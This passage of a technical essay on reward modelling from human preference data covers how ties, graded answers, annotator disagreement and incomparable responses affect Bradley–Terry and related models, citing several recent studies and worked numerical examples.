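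Agreement between people is harder to judge. The votes in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.489. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighting penalizes large differences more than small ones. After the researchers kept only the three most similar votes for each pair and removed pairs with widely spread votes, κ rose to 0.843. Because this filtering removed the votes that disagreed most, the increase doesn't show that the remaining grades are accurate.

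### When grades are worth collecting

The table uses the ordered-threshold model to show how much information the extra answers add. It treats α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 2 as known. Each gain is the percentage of additional votes that would improve the estimate of d by the same amount. The calculation assumes that annotators who are forced to choose pick the response they lean toward.

| d | Gain from adding a tie to a forced choice | Further gain from adding "much better" on each side |
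|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 8% |
| 1 | 26% | 24% |
| 2 | 43% | 86% |
| 3 | 55% | 186% |

Grades add little when the responses are close, because few annotators perceive a large difference. They are most useful when nearly everyone picks the same winner, because then only the strength of the preference shows how far apart the responses are. If a developer collects comparisons mainly between similar responses, a single tie option captures most of the information. A graded scale is better when pairs vary widely in quality and the size of the reward difference matters, as it does in reinforcement learning.

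A developer can merge grades later but can't recover them from coarser answers, just as ties can't be recovered from forced choices. But each extra option takes annotators time to consider. Some annotators who would otherwise have called a tie may also choose "slightly better", so the tie rate from a three-answer form probably doesn't carry over to a five-point one.

### Annotators who use the middle differently

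The thresholds also reflect how each annotator uses the scale. Suppose a second annotator perceives responses the same way as the first but has thresholds at 1.5 and 3 instead of 0.5 and 2. For a pair with d = 1, the first annotator answers "about the same" 20% of the time and the second 55%. If the developer applies the soft labels 0.95, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 to both, the estimate of d is 0.59 from the first annotator's answers and 0.35 from the second's. Both estimates are below the true value of 1, and they differ only because the annotators' thresholds differ.

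Sharing thresholds across annotators causes the same kind of distortion as sharing a tie parameter in the Rao–Kupper model, and the remedy is again to estimate them separately for each annotator. Here one number per annotator may not be enough, because someone may avoid the middle and also rarely say "much better".

Soft labels can also vary by annotator. If other people prefer A in 80% of the pairs that one annotator calls "A slightly better", the developer can use 0.8 as the label whenever that annotator gives that answer. The label would be higher for someone who calls many clear differences slight, and near 0.5 for someone who answers "slightly better" almost at random. The same check can reveal annotators who answer "about the same" when they can't judge, as people sometimes do with the midpoint of a rating scale. Neither method can use such answers properly, since both treat "about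 the same" as a point between two slight preferences.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested a related problem by moving training labels one grade up or down. Even when they moved every label, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Each label moved in a random direction, so the errors largely canceled out, although the paper describes them as systematic miscalibration. An annotator who overuses the middle always shifts labels toward zero. A more realistic test would give one simulated annotator a separate batch of pairs and shift all of that annotator's labels toward zero.

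## Shared indifference and disagreement between annotators

Annotators who use a scale the same way can still want different things from a response. Suppose ten people judge two pairs. For the first pair, all ten answer "no preference". For the second, five firmly choose A and five firmly choose B. The usual ways of pooling answers give both pairs the same result.

| | Ten ties | Five for A, five for B |
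|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Tie | Tie |
| Average vote (A = 1, tie = 0, B = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ties labeled 0.5 | d = 0 | d = 0 |
| Rao–Kupper or Davidson, shared tie parameter | d = 0 | d = 0 |
| People who rejected A | 0% | 50% |

If the trained language model always gives response A, nobody minds when everyone is indifferent between A and B, but when people are evenly split, half of them get the response they rejected.

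Half of the 20 answers are ties, so both tie models estimate that equal responses tie half the time. The reward differences don't show the problem, but the poor fit does. At that tie rate, the chance that ten people give no ties is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the chance that they give only ties is the same. With four annotators, the chance of no ties is about 6%, so a developer would need to look at many pairs together. If far more pairs than predicted have either no ties or only ties, one reward difference per pair can't explain the answers. The cause may still be something other than pluralism, such as prompts that few people understood. Giving each annotator a separate tie parameter doesn't solve the problem, because it only changes how readily a person calls a tie, not which response they prefer.

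### How often annotators choose opposite responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studes individual annotators' answers from two datasets. In MultiPref, annotators either chose a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the paper treats a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

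The paper calls a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, but excludes pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The fourth row of the table counts the pairs with at least one significant preference in each direction.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3–5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
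| Strongly opposed pairs | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted κ | 0.268 | 0.389 |

One dissenting annotator is enough for a pair to count as diverging, so the larger figures include many three-to-one votes. The strongly opposed pairs are closer to the second case in the ten-person example.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

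| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

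One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, with factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influencing over 75% of them. The labels are weaker evidence than this suggests, because they record how the responses differ, and the researchers had to infer that those differences influenced the annotators. One response is nearly always longer, and without labels for pairs that everyone agreed on, it's hard to know whether length differences are more common among diverging pairs. The samples are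 also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 38% figure runs from about 26% to 52%.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two kinds of annotators in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. In 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases.

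Across all 10,461 MultiPref pairs, how often the groups choose opposite winners depends almost entirely on how the analyst handles split votes within a group. A developer who records every split as a tie will see opposite winners in only 2.5% of pairs. If A instead wins whenever at least one of a group's two annotators chose it, the figure is 29.8%.

Jha considers 9.2% a lower bound, because pairs with unanimous groups are probably easier. But random error alone could produce that figure. If every annotator independently picked the better response 82% of the time and never called a tie, two unanimous groups of two would still choose opposite winners in about 9% of cases. A better test of whether the groups want different things would be to check whether experts agree with each other more often than with crowdworkers.

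### Telling differences in taste from error

Even strongly opposed votes can come from error. In the ordered-threshold model with α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 2, if four annotators share a true reward difference of 1, at least one will answer "A much better" and another "B much better" in about 11% of pairs. That matches the share in MultiPref, although these thresholds are only an example. Counting opposed votes therefore can't establish that people have different values.

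Ghafouri and colleagues think much of the research on pluralism overlooks this problem by assuming that every answer is a preference. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political questions at different times. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, average harm ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators' ratings were evidently skewed in one direction, so adding more such annotators would not cancel the error.

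Repeated judgments can separate lasting differences from error. Suppose each annotator has some fixed chance p of choosing A over B, and p varies between annotators. Let R be the rate at which people repeat their own choice and S the rate at which two different people agree on the same pair. Then

R − S = 2 × the variance of p between annotators.

If everyone has the same p, people agree with others as often as they agree with themselves, and the variance of p across people is zero. Suppose instead that people disagree with their own earlier answer on 10% of pairs and with someone else's answer on 40%. The difference of 30 percentage points comes from lasting differences between people, which account for three-quarters of the disagreement between them.

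For the pair that split five to five, asking the same ten annotators again would usually show whether they were indifferent or disagreed. If they had chosen at random, about half would change their answer, and the chance that none would is about 0.001. If they held firm preferences, nearly all would choose the same response again.

People often changed their answers in the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, so some disagreement between annotators is likely even if they all value the same things. But R alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement is lasting. Developers also need to measure S on the same pairs, waiting long enough between rounds for people to forget their first answers.

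Annotators can also disagree consistently because they interpret the question differently, even if they share the same values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive and actionable, respectively. Each would give the same answer on a retest. The developer could ask them a more specific question about the pair, such as which response gives more useful information. If they then agree, clearer instructions are a better solution than separate reward models.

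Reading behavior may offer a cheaper clue to whether annotators agree. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that re-reading was associated with agreement between annotators, while longer and more circular reading paths were associated with disagreement. It suggests treating unusually fast reading as a sign of careless work and repeated re-reading as a sign of low confidence. The second suggestion fits poorly with the finding that people who re-read tended to agree. These associations can help a developer decide which answers to collect again, but they can't classify an individual answer.

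### How standard reward models score these pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They trained one to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings directly, using a single combined rating for each response. The table shows the average difference between its predicted ratings for the two responses in a pair.

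| Type of pair | Average predicted difference |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.86 |
| Diverging | 1.22 |
| Strongly opposed | 1.34 |

The score difference is larger for strongly opposed pairs than for diverging pairs in general, and closer to the difference for pairs with an agreed winner. It would be smaller if it reflected how much annotators agreed. A language model trained on these scores would learn to produce one side's preferred response almost as strongly as if all annotators had preferred it.

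This happens partly because developers often reduce several votes to a majority before training, so a three-to-one vote becomes a full win. Training on every vote separately doesn't solve the problem, because a three-to-one vote gives a reward difference of d = log 3, or about 1.1, whether the fourth person made a mistake or had a different preference. The network also generalizes from other pairs. If most annotators like detailed answers, it will favor the longer response even on a prompt where people are evenly divided.

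### What Bradley–Terry learns from mixed annotators

When annotators' preferences differ, Bradley–Terry training in effect combines them using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it ranks responses by their Borda count, which in this setting is a response's average share of wins against the other responses.

The proof is short. Suppose a developer compares all responses to a prompt equally often, has unlimited data and lets every response have any score. If a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie, training stops changing the scores r when, for every response y,

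the average of σ(r_y − r_z) over all responses z = the average share of annotators who prefer y to z.

The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side is the same increasing function of r_y for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Suppose a question asks about a disputed policy. Response A argues for the policy, B argues against it, and C describes both positions. A hundred annotators rank the responses as follows.

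| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A | C | B |
| 39 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | A |

The next table gives each response's share of wins and its score from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these shares, with the scores averaging zero.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | — | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0.03 |
| B | 49% | — | 39% | 44% | −0.16 |
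| C | 49% | 61% | — | 55% | 0.13 |

C gets the highest score because nobody ranked it last, although only ten people ranked it first and a majority prefers A to C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes how the rule favors compromises that no group strongly objects to, but can also favor bland responses over distinctive ones.

If the developer takes the majority vote on each pair before training, A wins instead, because it beats both other responses. This is called the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Here, converting votes to a single label changes which response the language model learns to prefer, even though it may look like data cleaning.

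The Borda count can include ties by counting each one as half a win for each response. Suppose 20 of A's 51 supporters see no difference between A and C. A's share against C falls from 51% to 41%, so its Borda count drops to 46% and C's rises to 60%. A response can have a Borda count of 50% because it ties with every other response, or because half the annotators love it and the other half reject it. Davidson scores follow the same order as the Borda count when all pairs are compared equally often, and they don't distinguish these two cases either. Dropping ties removes more comparisons from some pairs than from others, so the final scores may not follow the Borda order.

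The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an admissions chatbot whose users are mostly high-income students. Most of them prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users would gain 1 point of benefit from the other content and 20% would gain 10 points from the grant information. Including the grant information would give users 1.2 points more benefit on average, but a Bradley–Terry model would score it 1.39 lower than the other content because only 20% of users prefer it.

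Annotators can also exploit the rule. In the policy example, if ten of A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer B to C, the Borda counts would be 51% for A, 49% for B and 50% for C, and A would win. This is probably a small risk with paid annotators who see random pairs, but a larger one if a company trains on feedback from users who care about the outcome.

Real reward models can't represent every possible assignment of scores to responses. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. It proves that Bradley–Terry training can then rank a response below one that every annotator likes less, which can't happen under the Borda count. The proof uses a specially constructed case, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. With sparse data and limited models, the Borda result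 is best taken as describing what training tends toward.

### Keeping each annotator's answers

Developers can study or model disagreement only if they store the individual answers, preferably with an anonymous identifier for each annotator. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for developers to publish such data and notes that HelpSteer2, which originally contained only averages, now includes individual annotations. Jha tried four datasets and could use only two. In PRISM, one of the others, only one person judged the responses in each conversation.

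Collecting several answers per pair costs much more than storing them. A budget of 40,000 answers covers 40,000 pairs with one annotator each or 10,000 pairs with four each. A developer can reduce the cost by collecting several answers for a random sample of pairs and one for the rest. The sample then shows which kinds of prompts produce disagreement.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

A reward model can predict both people's average opinion of a response and how widely their opinions vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this approach to detect hidden context, their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the model's input. For example, annotators judged one part of HH-RLHF on helpfulness and another on harmlessness, but the model's input doesn't show which criterion applied. They report that their model identified responses on which the two criteria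 conflict. Penalizing these uncertain responses made the reward model much less likely to favor responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to use ties and grades. Their network gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. The difference between the two responses' rewards then follows a normal distribution with

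mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B.

As in the ordered-threshold model, each answer covers a range of this difference. The thresholds are 0.5 for a slight preference and 1.5 for a significant one. The correlation ρ is used only in training and grows with the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A higher ρ narrows the distribution, on the assumption that people judge similar responses alike.

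This model can represent both cases in the ten-person example. The table uses a mean difference of zero and two values for the standard deviation of the difference.

| Standard deviation | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 2% | 95% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models could identify pairs on which annotators had strongly opposed preferences. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair of this kind as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the Bradley–Terry models, the researchers treated a smaller reward difference as a sign of disagreement. They measured accuracy against every annotator's choice.

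| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, no ties or grades | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, ties and grades | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five ratings | — | — | 65.9% | 0.648 |

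The new models find opposed pairs better than Bradley–Terry does, with almost no loss of accuracy. The version that ignored ties and grades did worse, though it also differed in other ways. An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. It is enough to choose pairs to annotate again, but automatically removing the pairs this model flags would also remove many on which people agree.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that data recording only winners and losers can't determine the scale of these distributions, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In their experiments, a plain mean-and-variance model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. When trained on MultiPref, for example, it scored 73.2% on RewardBench, and Bradley–Terry scored 71.7%.

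They address this by adding two labels to each response, one for whether it exceeds a low standard of quality and one for whether it exceeds a high standard. This raised the RewardBench score to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Other reward models and language models supplied the labels, so part of the gain may come from the information in those labels rather than from a better estimate of the variance. RewardBench also doesn't test whether a model detects disagreement.

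Recorded ties can help with the same problem. Zhang and colleagues fix the tie range at 0.5 on either side of zero, so doubling the means and standard deviations would change the predicted share of ties. Ties therefore help set the scale of the rewards in this kind of model.

A predicted distribution has two further drawbacks. Its variance combines differences in taste with random error, so the developer can't tell which one made a pair divisive. The developer must also decide how to use the distribution. Fang and colleagues tried rewarding a low percentile instead of the mean, which favors responses that few people dislike. When they used the model to choose among several responses, a separate reward model gave higher scores to the ones picked this way. But a cautious rule like this penalizes distinctive responses even more than the Borda count does.

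### Separate rewards for groups or persons

If the five people who chose A and the five who chose B belong to recognizable groups, the developer can train a reward model for each group. One model would learn a positive reward difference and the other a negative one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites several methods of this kind, including MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to raise the reward of the group that a shared model serves worst. It also cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some demographic groups.

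Training a separate reward model for each group of annotators shows where the groups disagree, but the developer still has to decide how to handle the disagreement. Averaging the two groups' rewards brings the difference between the responses back to zero. Using the right reward for each user requires information that the user may not want to provide. Each group's model also learns from less data, and people within a group still disagree.

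Rewards can be fitted to each person without assigning people to fixed groups. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the features that a language model computes for each response, subtracts the rejected response's features from the chosen one's, and finds the main directions in which these differences vary. Each direction becomes a separate reward. For a new user, the method weights each reward by e^(−L), where L is that reward's average Bradley–Terry loss on a few of the user's comparisons.

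Some of these rewards matched particular tastes much better than a single reward did. With a small model, the single reward chose the funnier response in 69.0% of test pairs, and the best of the separate rewards did so in 96.4%. For user-friendliness, the figures were 50.6% and 79.8%. But the researchers picked the best of 100 rewards using the same test pairs that produced these scores, with just over 80 pairs in each category. If all 100 rewards guessed at random, the best would typically score about 64%, so luck can explain only part of the gain.

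Adapting to a person is harder than identifying one good reward in hindsight. Under the weighting formula, a reward with a loss of 0.3 gets only about 1.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.7, so rewards that match the user poorly still have considerable influence. If a user's few answers are inconsistent, the weights will partly reflect error, so a developer should ask the user to repeat some comparisons before personalizing.

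### Asking a clarifying question

Sometimes the language model can reply with a clarifying question. About a fifth of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined involved an unclear task. For example, a model told to act as a database server could ask whether the user wants a simulated command line. This needs no information about groups, but it adds a turn to the conversation, which is only worthwhile if the possible answers differ substantially. It wouldn't make sense to ask every user how long each answer should be.

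Common evaluation methods can discourage clarifying questions. Many developers use a language model as a judge to compare responses. On MultiPref, the judge Zhang and colleagues tested chose a winner about as often for diverging pairs (73.8%) as for pairs with an agreed winner (73.1%). On a set of unclear prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Some users may share the judge's preference for an immediate answer, so the lower score isn't necessarily a mistake.

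The researchers also used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Eight were unclear. For six of these, one of the tested models asked the user for clarification, and the model that asked lost five of the six comparisons. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would keep the benchmark from penalizing models for asking, but it would no longer test whether they ask when they should.

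## Responses that annotators cannot rank

A single annotator can also be torn between two responses. Suppose a user has sent a novel to forty literary agents, received forty rejections and asks what to do. Response A candidly explains that the opening chapters are slow. Response B comforts the user by explaining how common rejection is, even for writers who later succeed. An annotator may call this a tie because the responses are incomparable rather than equally good.

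### The small-improvement argument

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that such a tie can't always mean equality, and Ruth Chang and others have since developed this as the small-improvement argument. Let A+ be a slightly better version of A, such as the same candid response with one more useful comment on the opening.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
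3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.

So A and B are not equally good. Step 3 would be false for two careful paraphrases of one answer, because a small correction to one would make it the better response.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the argument to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother. If the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought, he would probably still have no preference. Wang argues that the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict exactly what each option would achieve, so the difficulty isn't a lack of information. A minority of philosophers think instead that the options have a definite ranking, which the student doesn't know.

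Chang argues that A and B are still comparable. Suppose someone improves a very poor comforting response, which is clearly worse than A, in small steps until it becomes B. According to Chang, no single small step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Since neither A nor B is better and they aren't equal, she calls them "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Whether they are on a par or incomparable matters little for a reward model, because either relation would produce ties that remain after one response is slightly improved.

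### Thresholds and vagueness

R. Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom underlies the Davidson model, offered a simpler explanation of such ties in 1956. In his example, the first of 401 cups of coffee has one cube of sugar, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. Someone who prefers one cube to five prefers the first cup to the last, but has no preference between neighboring cups because they can't taste the difference. Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. Every cup has an exact value, but the person reports a preference only when the difference in value exceeds a threshold, as in the Rao–Kupper model without the noise.

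A threshold can reproduce all the judgments in the small-improvement argument. Suppose A, B and A+ have values of −0.6, 0 and 0.6, and the threshold is 1. The annotator notices that A+ is better than A, because they differ by 1.2, but ties both with B, because each differs from B by only 0.6.

In 1997, John Broome proposed that the difficulty arises because "better" is vague. Just as nobody can name the exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, there may be no exact point at which an improving A becomes better than B. In between, the claim that A is better would be neither true nor false. Broome found true incomparability implausible because he thought it would require sharp boundaries, where one tiny improvement turns "not better" into "better". His argument depends on a principle about comparisons that other philosophers have challenged. If he is right, steps 1 and 3 are not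 strictly true, and the argument doesn't prove that A and B are unequal.

### Testing with a series of improvements

A developer can test for a threshold by improving one of two tied responses. If A ties with B, A is at most one threshold below B. A may still tie with B after one noticeable improvement, but it must beat B after two, because together they raise A by more than two thresholds.

Another test is to improve each response once, turning A into A+ and B into B+. Suppose annotators prefer A+ to A and B+ to B. If they still call A+ tied with B and B+ tied with A, a single fixed threshold can't explain their judgments, because it would require at least one improved response to beat the other original.

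The table shows the difference for an annotator with a threshold of 0.5. A scores 7 for candor and 2 for kindness, and B scores 2 and 7. Each improvement adds the same amount to both of A's scores, giving A+. In the third column, the annotator weights candor and kindness equally. In the last column, the annotator considers any weight on candor from 30% to 70% reasonable and reports a preference only if A+ leads B by more than the threshold at every such weight.

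| Improvement | A+ against A | A+ against B, one weight | A+ against B, range of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| 0.6 | A+ wins | A+ wins | Tie |
| 1.2 | A+ wins | A+ wins | Tie |
| 2.4 | A+ wins | A+ wins | Tie |
| 3.0 | A+ wins | A+ wins | A+ wins |

Real judgments vary, so the developer would have to compare how often A+ beats A with how often it beats B. Under the Rao–Kupper model, these rates should be equal if A and B have equal scores. A much lower rate against B would be evidence against a tie threshold shared by both pairs.

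It would not prove incomparability, though. Annotators may find two very different responses harder to compare than two versions of one response, and so have a larger threshold for unlike responses. A threshold of 2.5 for these pairs would produce the last column of the table exactly. More time or better information should shrink such a threshold but shouldn't settle a conflict between values. The series also can't easily distinguish incomparability from vagueness, since both predict a long run of ties. Broome's view suggests that annotators will hesitate more near the ends of the run, but ordinary noise would blur the ends too.

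### What a single score does with these ties

A scalar reward, which gives each response one number, can't represent all three judgments. If A and A+ both have the same score as B, A+ can't score higher than A, so training produces a compromise. Suppose a developer labels the two ties 0.5 and A+ over A as a full win, with equal weight on each pair. The loss is lowest when A+ scores 0.76 above B and A scores 0.76 below it. The model then predicts that A+ beats B 68% of the time, although the annotator called a tie. It also predicts that A+ beats A only 82% of the time, while training on that pair alone would push the figure toward 100%. Labeling incomparable pairs 0.5 can therefore weaken the reward for real improvements.

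Without the improved version, the reward model learns to give A and B nearly the same score, so any small bonus determines which one scores higher. Suppose the reward model has learned to add 0.2 for warm phrases, and the reference model is equally likely to write either response. With β = 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF problem multiplies the odds of the comforting response by e², or 7.4, and the trained model writes it 88% of the time. With a bonus of 0.5, this rises to 99%. The same bonus would apply to every similar prompt, so users who ask for an honest opinion of a novel, a business plan or a medical decision would nearly always get comfort.

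Picking a response arbitrarily may do no harm for a single prompt, since the annotator found neither response better. Wang notes that picking arbitrarily seems fine when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for the choice Sartre's student faced. Many annotation pairs are more like the holiday choice. Arbitrary picks matter more when a language model makes the same serious trade-off for millions of people and nobody has decided how it should be made.

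### An "incomparable" answer

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* proposes four answers: A is better, B is better, the two are equal, or they are incomparable. The reward has a separate score for each quality. The developer sets the number of qualities, but the model infers the scores from overall comparisons.

For two qualities, let s be A's lead in candor and t its lead in kindness, either of which can be negative. The probabilities of the four answers are in the ratio

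A better : B better : equal : incomparable = e^((s+t)/2) : e^(−(s+t)/2) : e^a : e^(b + c·|s−t|/√2)

The parameters a and b set how readily the annotator gives the last two answers, and c sets how strongly a conflict between the qualities leads to "incomparable". With only one quality and no "incomparable" answer, this is the Davidson model with ν = e^a. The table uses a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, as in the paper's experiment.

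| Lead in candor | Lead in kindness | A better | B better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 | 3 | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| 3 | −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |
| 3.5 | −2.5 | 12% | 5% | 20% | 63% |

The last row improves A slightly on both qualities, and "incomparable" remains by far the most likely answer, as the small-improvement argument requires.

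The formula measures how much the two leads differ, not whether they favor different responses. With c = 1, a response that leads by 10 in candor and by 1 in kindness gets "incomparable" 70% of the time, although it is better on both. The paper shows that this can't happen with two qualities if c is below about 0.71. With three qualities, c must be between about 0.31 and 0.61 to meet all the paper's requirements, and with four or more, no value meets them all.

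Training is also harder than with a scalar reward. An "incomparable" answer fits equally well whether A is more candid and B kinder or the reverse, but it fits poorly if the responses score the same on both qualities. The loss therefore has separate minima with higher loss between them, and training can stop at the wrong one. The paper proves that every model meeting its basic requirements has this problem when there are two or more qualities. It gives a method for finding the best solution with two qualities but leaves the case of three open.

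Even with unlimited data, developers may not be able to tell what each score means. With two qualities, the answers determine the scores except for their labels and the size of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many mixtures of the qualities predict the same answers, so only the total of the scores is certain. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by asking for a separate comparison on each quality, as some do for helpfulness and harmlessness, but annotators then have more questions to answer.

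The paper's one experiment used 5,000 comparisons of 20-step paths on a five-by-five grid, made by a simulated expert who followed the model exactly. With two goals, reaching a corner and staying near the top row, training recovered both sets of rewards well. With a third goal, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the rewards for the other two. The results match the theory, but the experiment didn't test whether people use the fourth answer as the model assumes or whether the method works on text.

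If a reward model gives each response several scores, someone still has to decide how much each score counts. The developer can set the weights, train several models with different weights, or let users choose, for instance with a setting for how blunt the feedback should be. The advantage over a scalar reward is that someone makes this choice openly.

### Sets of utilities

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also represent one person's values with several utility functions. In one simulated example, the first option has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, and the second has 9.1 and 8.88. Neither option is higher on both, so the person keeps both. From 100 such choices, their method recovered two utility functions that explained them. They distinguish this incomparability from a failure to detect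 a small difference.

When a form forces a choice, an annotator who cannot rank two responses has to weigh their qualities against each other, and the weights may change from one occasion to the next. Suppose an annotator gives candor and kindness an average weight of 0.5 each, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If response A leads by 1 in candor and the responses are equally kind, A's average lead is 0.5, and the annotator picks A every time. If A leads by 5 in candor and trails by 4 in kindness, its average lead is still 0.5, but the annotator picks it only about 71% of the time.

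A Bradley–Terry model treats the second pair as a close one, with d = 0.9, judged by an annotator who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that forced choices can make a fully rational person look irrational. Researchers should therefore be cautious about removing inconsistent annotators, as Ghafouri and colleagues did, because some of them may have judged more pairs with real conflicts. However, the result depends on the assumption that weights vary between choices, because an annotator who always breaks such ties in favor of candor would look perfectly consistent.

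Wang suggests building the same idea into a reward model by training several scalar rewards, each with slightly different weights on the same objectives. If all of them score A higher, the system prefers A. If all of them score the responses equally, it is indifferent, and if they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. Apart from the threshold, this is the rule in the last column of the table of improvements. Wang hasn't tested it. The disagreement would have to come from weights that people consider reasonable. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points might instead disagree because the data contained too few examples of a certain kind.

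The range of weights also matters because a choice can be easy even when each option is better in some respect. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Similarly, a response that is slightly kinder but recommends a dangerous dose of a drug is worse than a safe one. If the safe response scores 10 points higher on accuracy and 1 point lower on kindness, it scores higher overall at every weight on accuracy between 30% and 70%.

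Another option is to give each response a range of values instead of one number, so that A beats B only if A's whole range lies above B's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists such intervals among the alternatives to scalar rewards, along with rewards that have several components. Intervals are simpler than multi-component rewards, but they fail in the same case as a fixed threshold. If A+ beats A and B+ beats B, then either A+ must beat B or B+ must beat A. If an annotator still can't rank the two responses after a small improvement to either one, the model needs at least two scores per response.

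### Criteria other than preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether preferences are the right target. They propose that an AI system follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. An annotator would then judge which response a good assistant, tutor or editor should give. In the rejected novelist's case, the standard for an editor might clearly favor candor, which would break the tie.

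They suggest describing human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options on each value separately, then trade the values off where they can, and finally decide. The second stage may leave some pairs unranked. An annotation form could follow these stages by asking about candor and kindness before asking for the overall choice. The developer could then see whether a tie came from two similar evaluations or from two opposite ones.

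Wang objects that standards for a role can also conflict. A doctor should be both honest and compassionate, but the standard for a good doctor may not specify how much of one to give up for the other. A more specific criterion would remove some ties, particularly those caused by the vagueness of "better", but it would leave others. Using one also moves part of the decision from the annotators to whoever writes the criterion.

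### Can annotators recognize incomparability?

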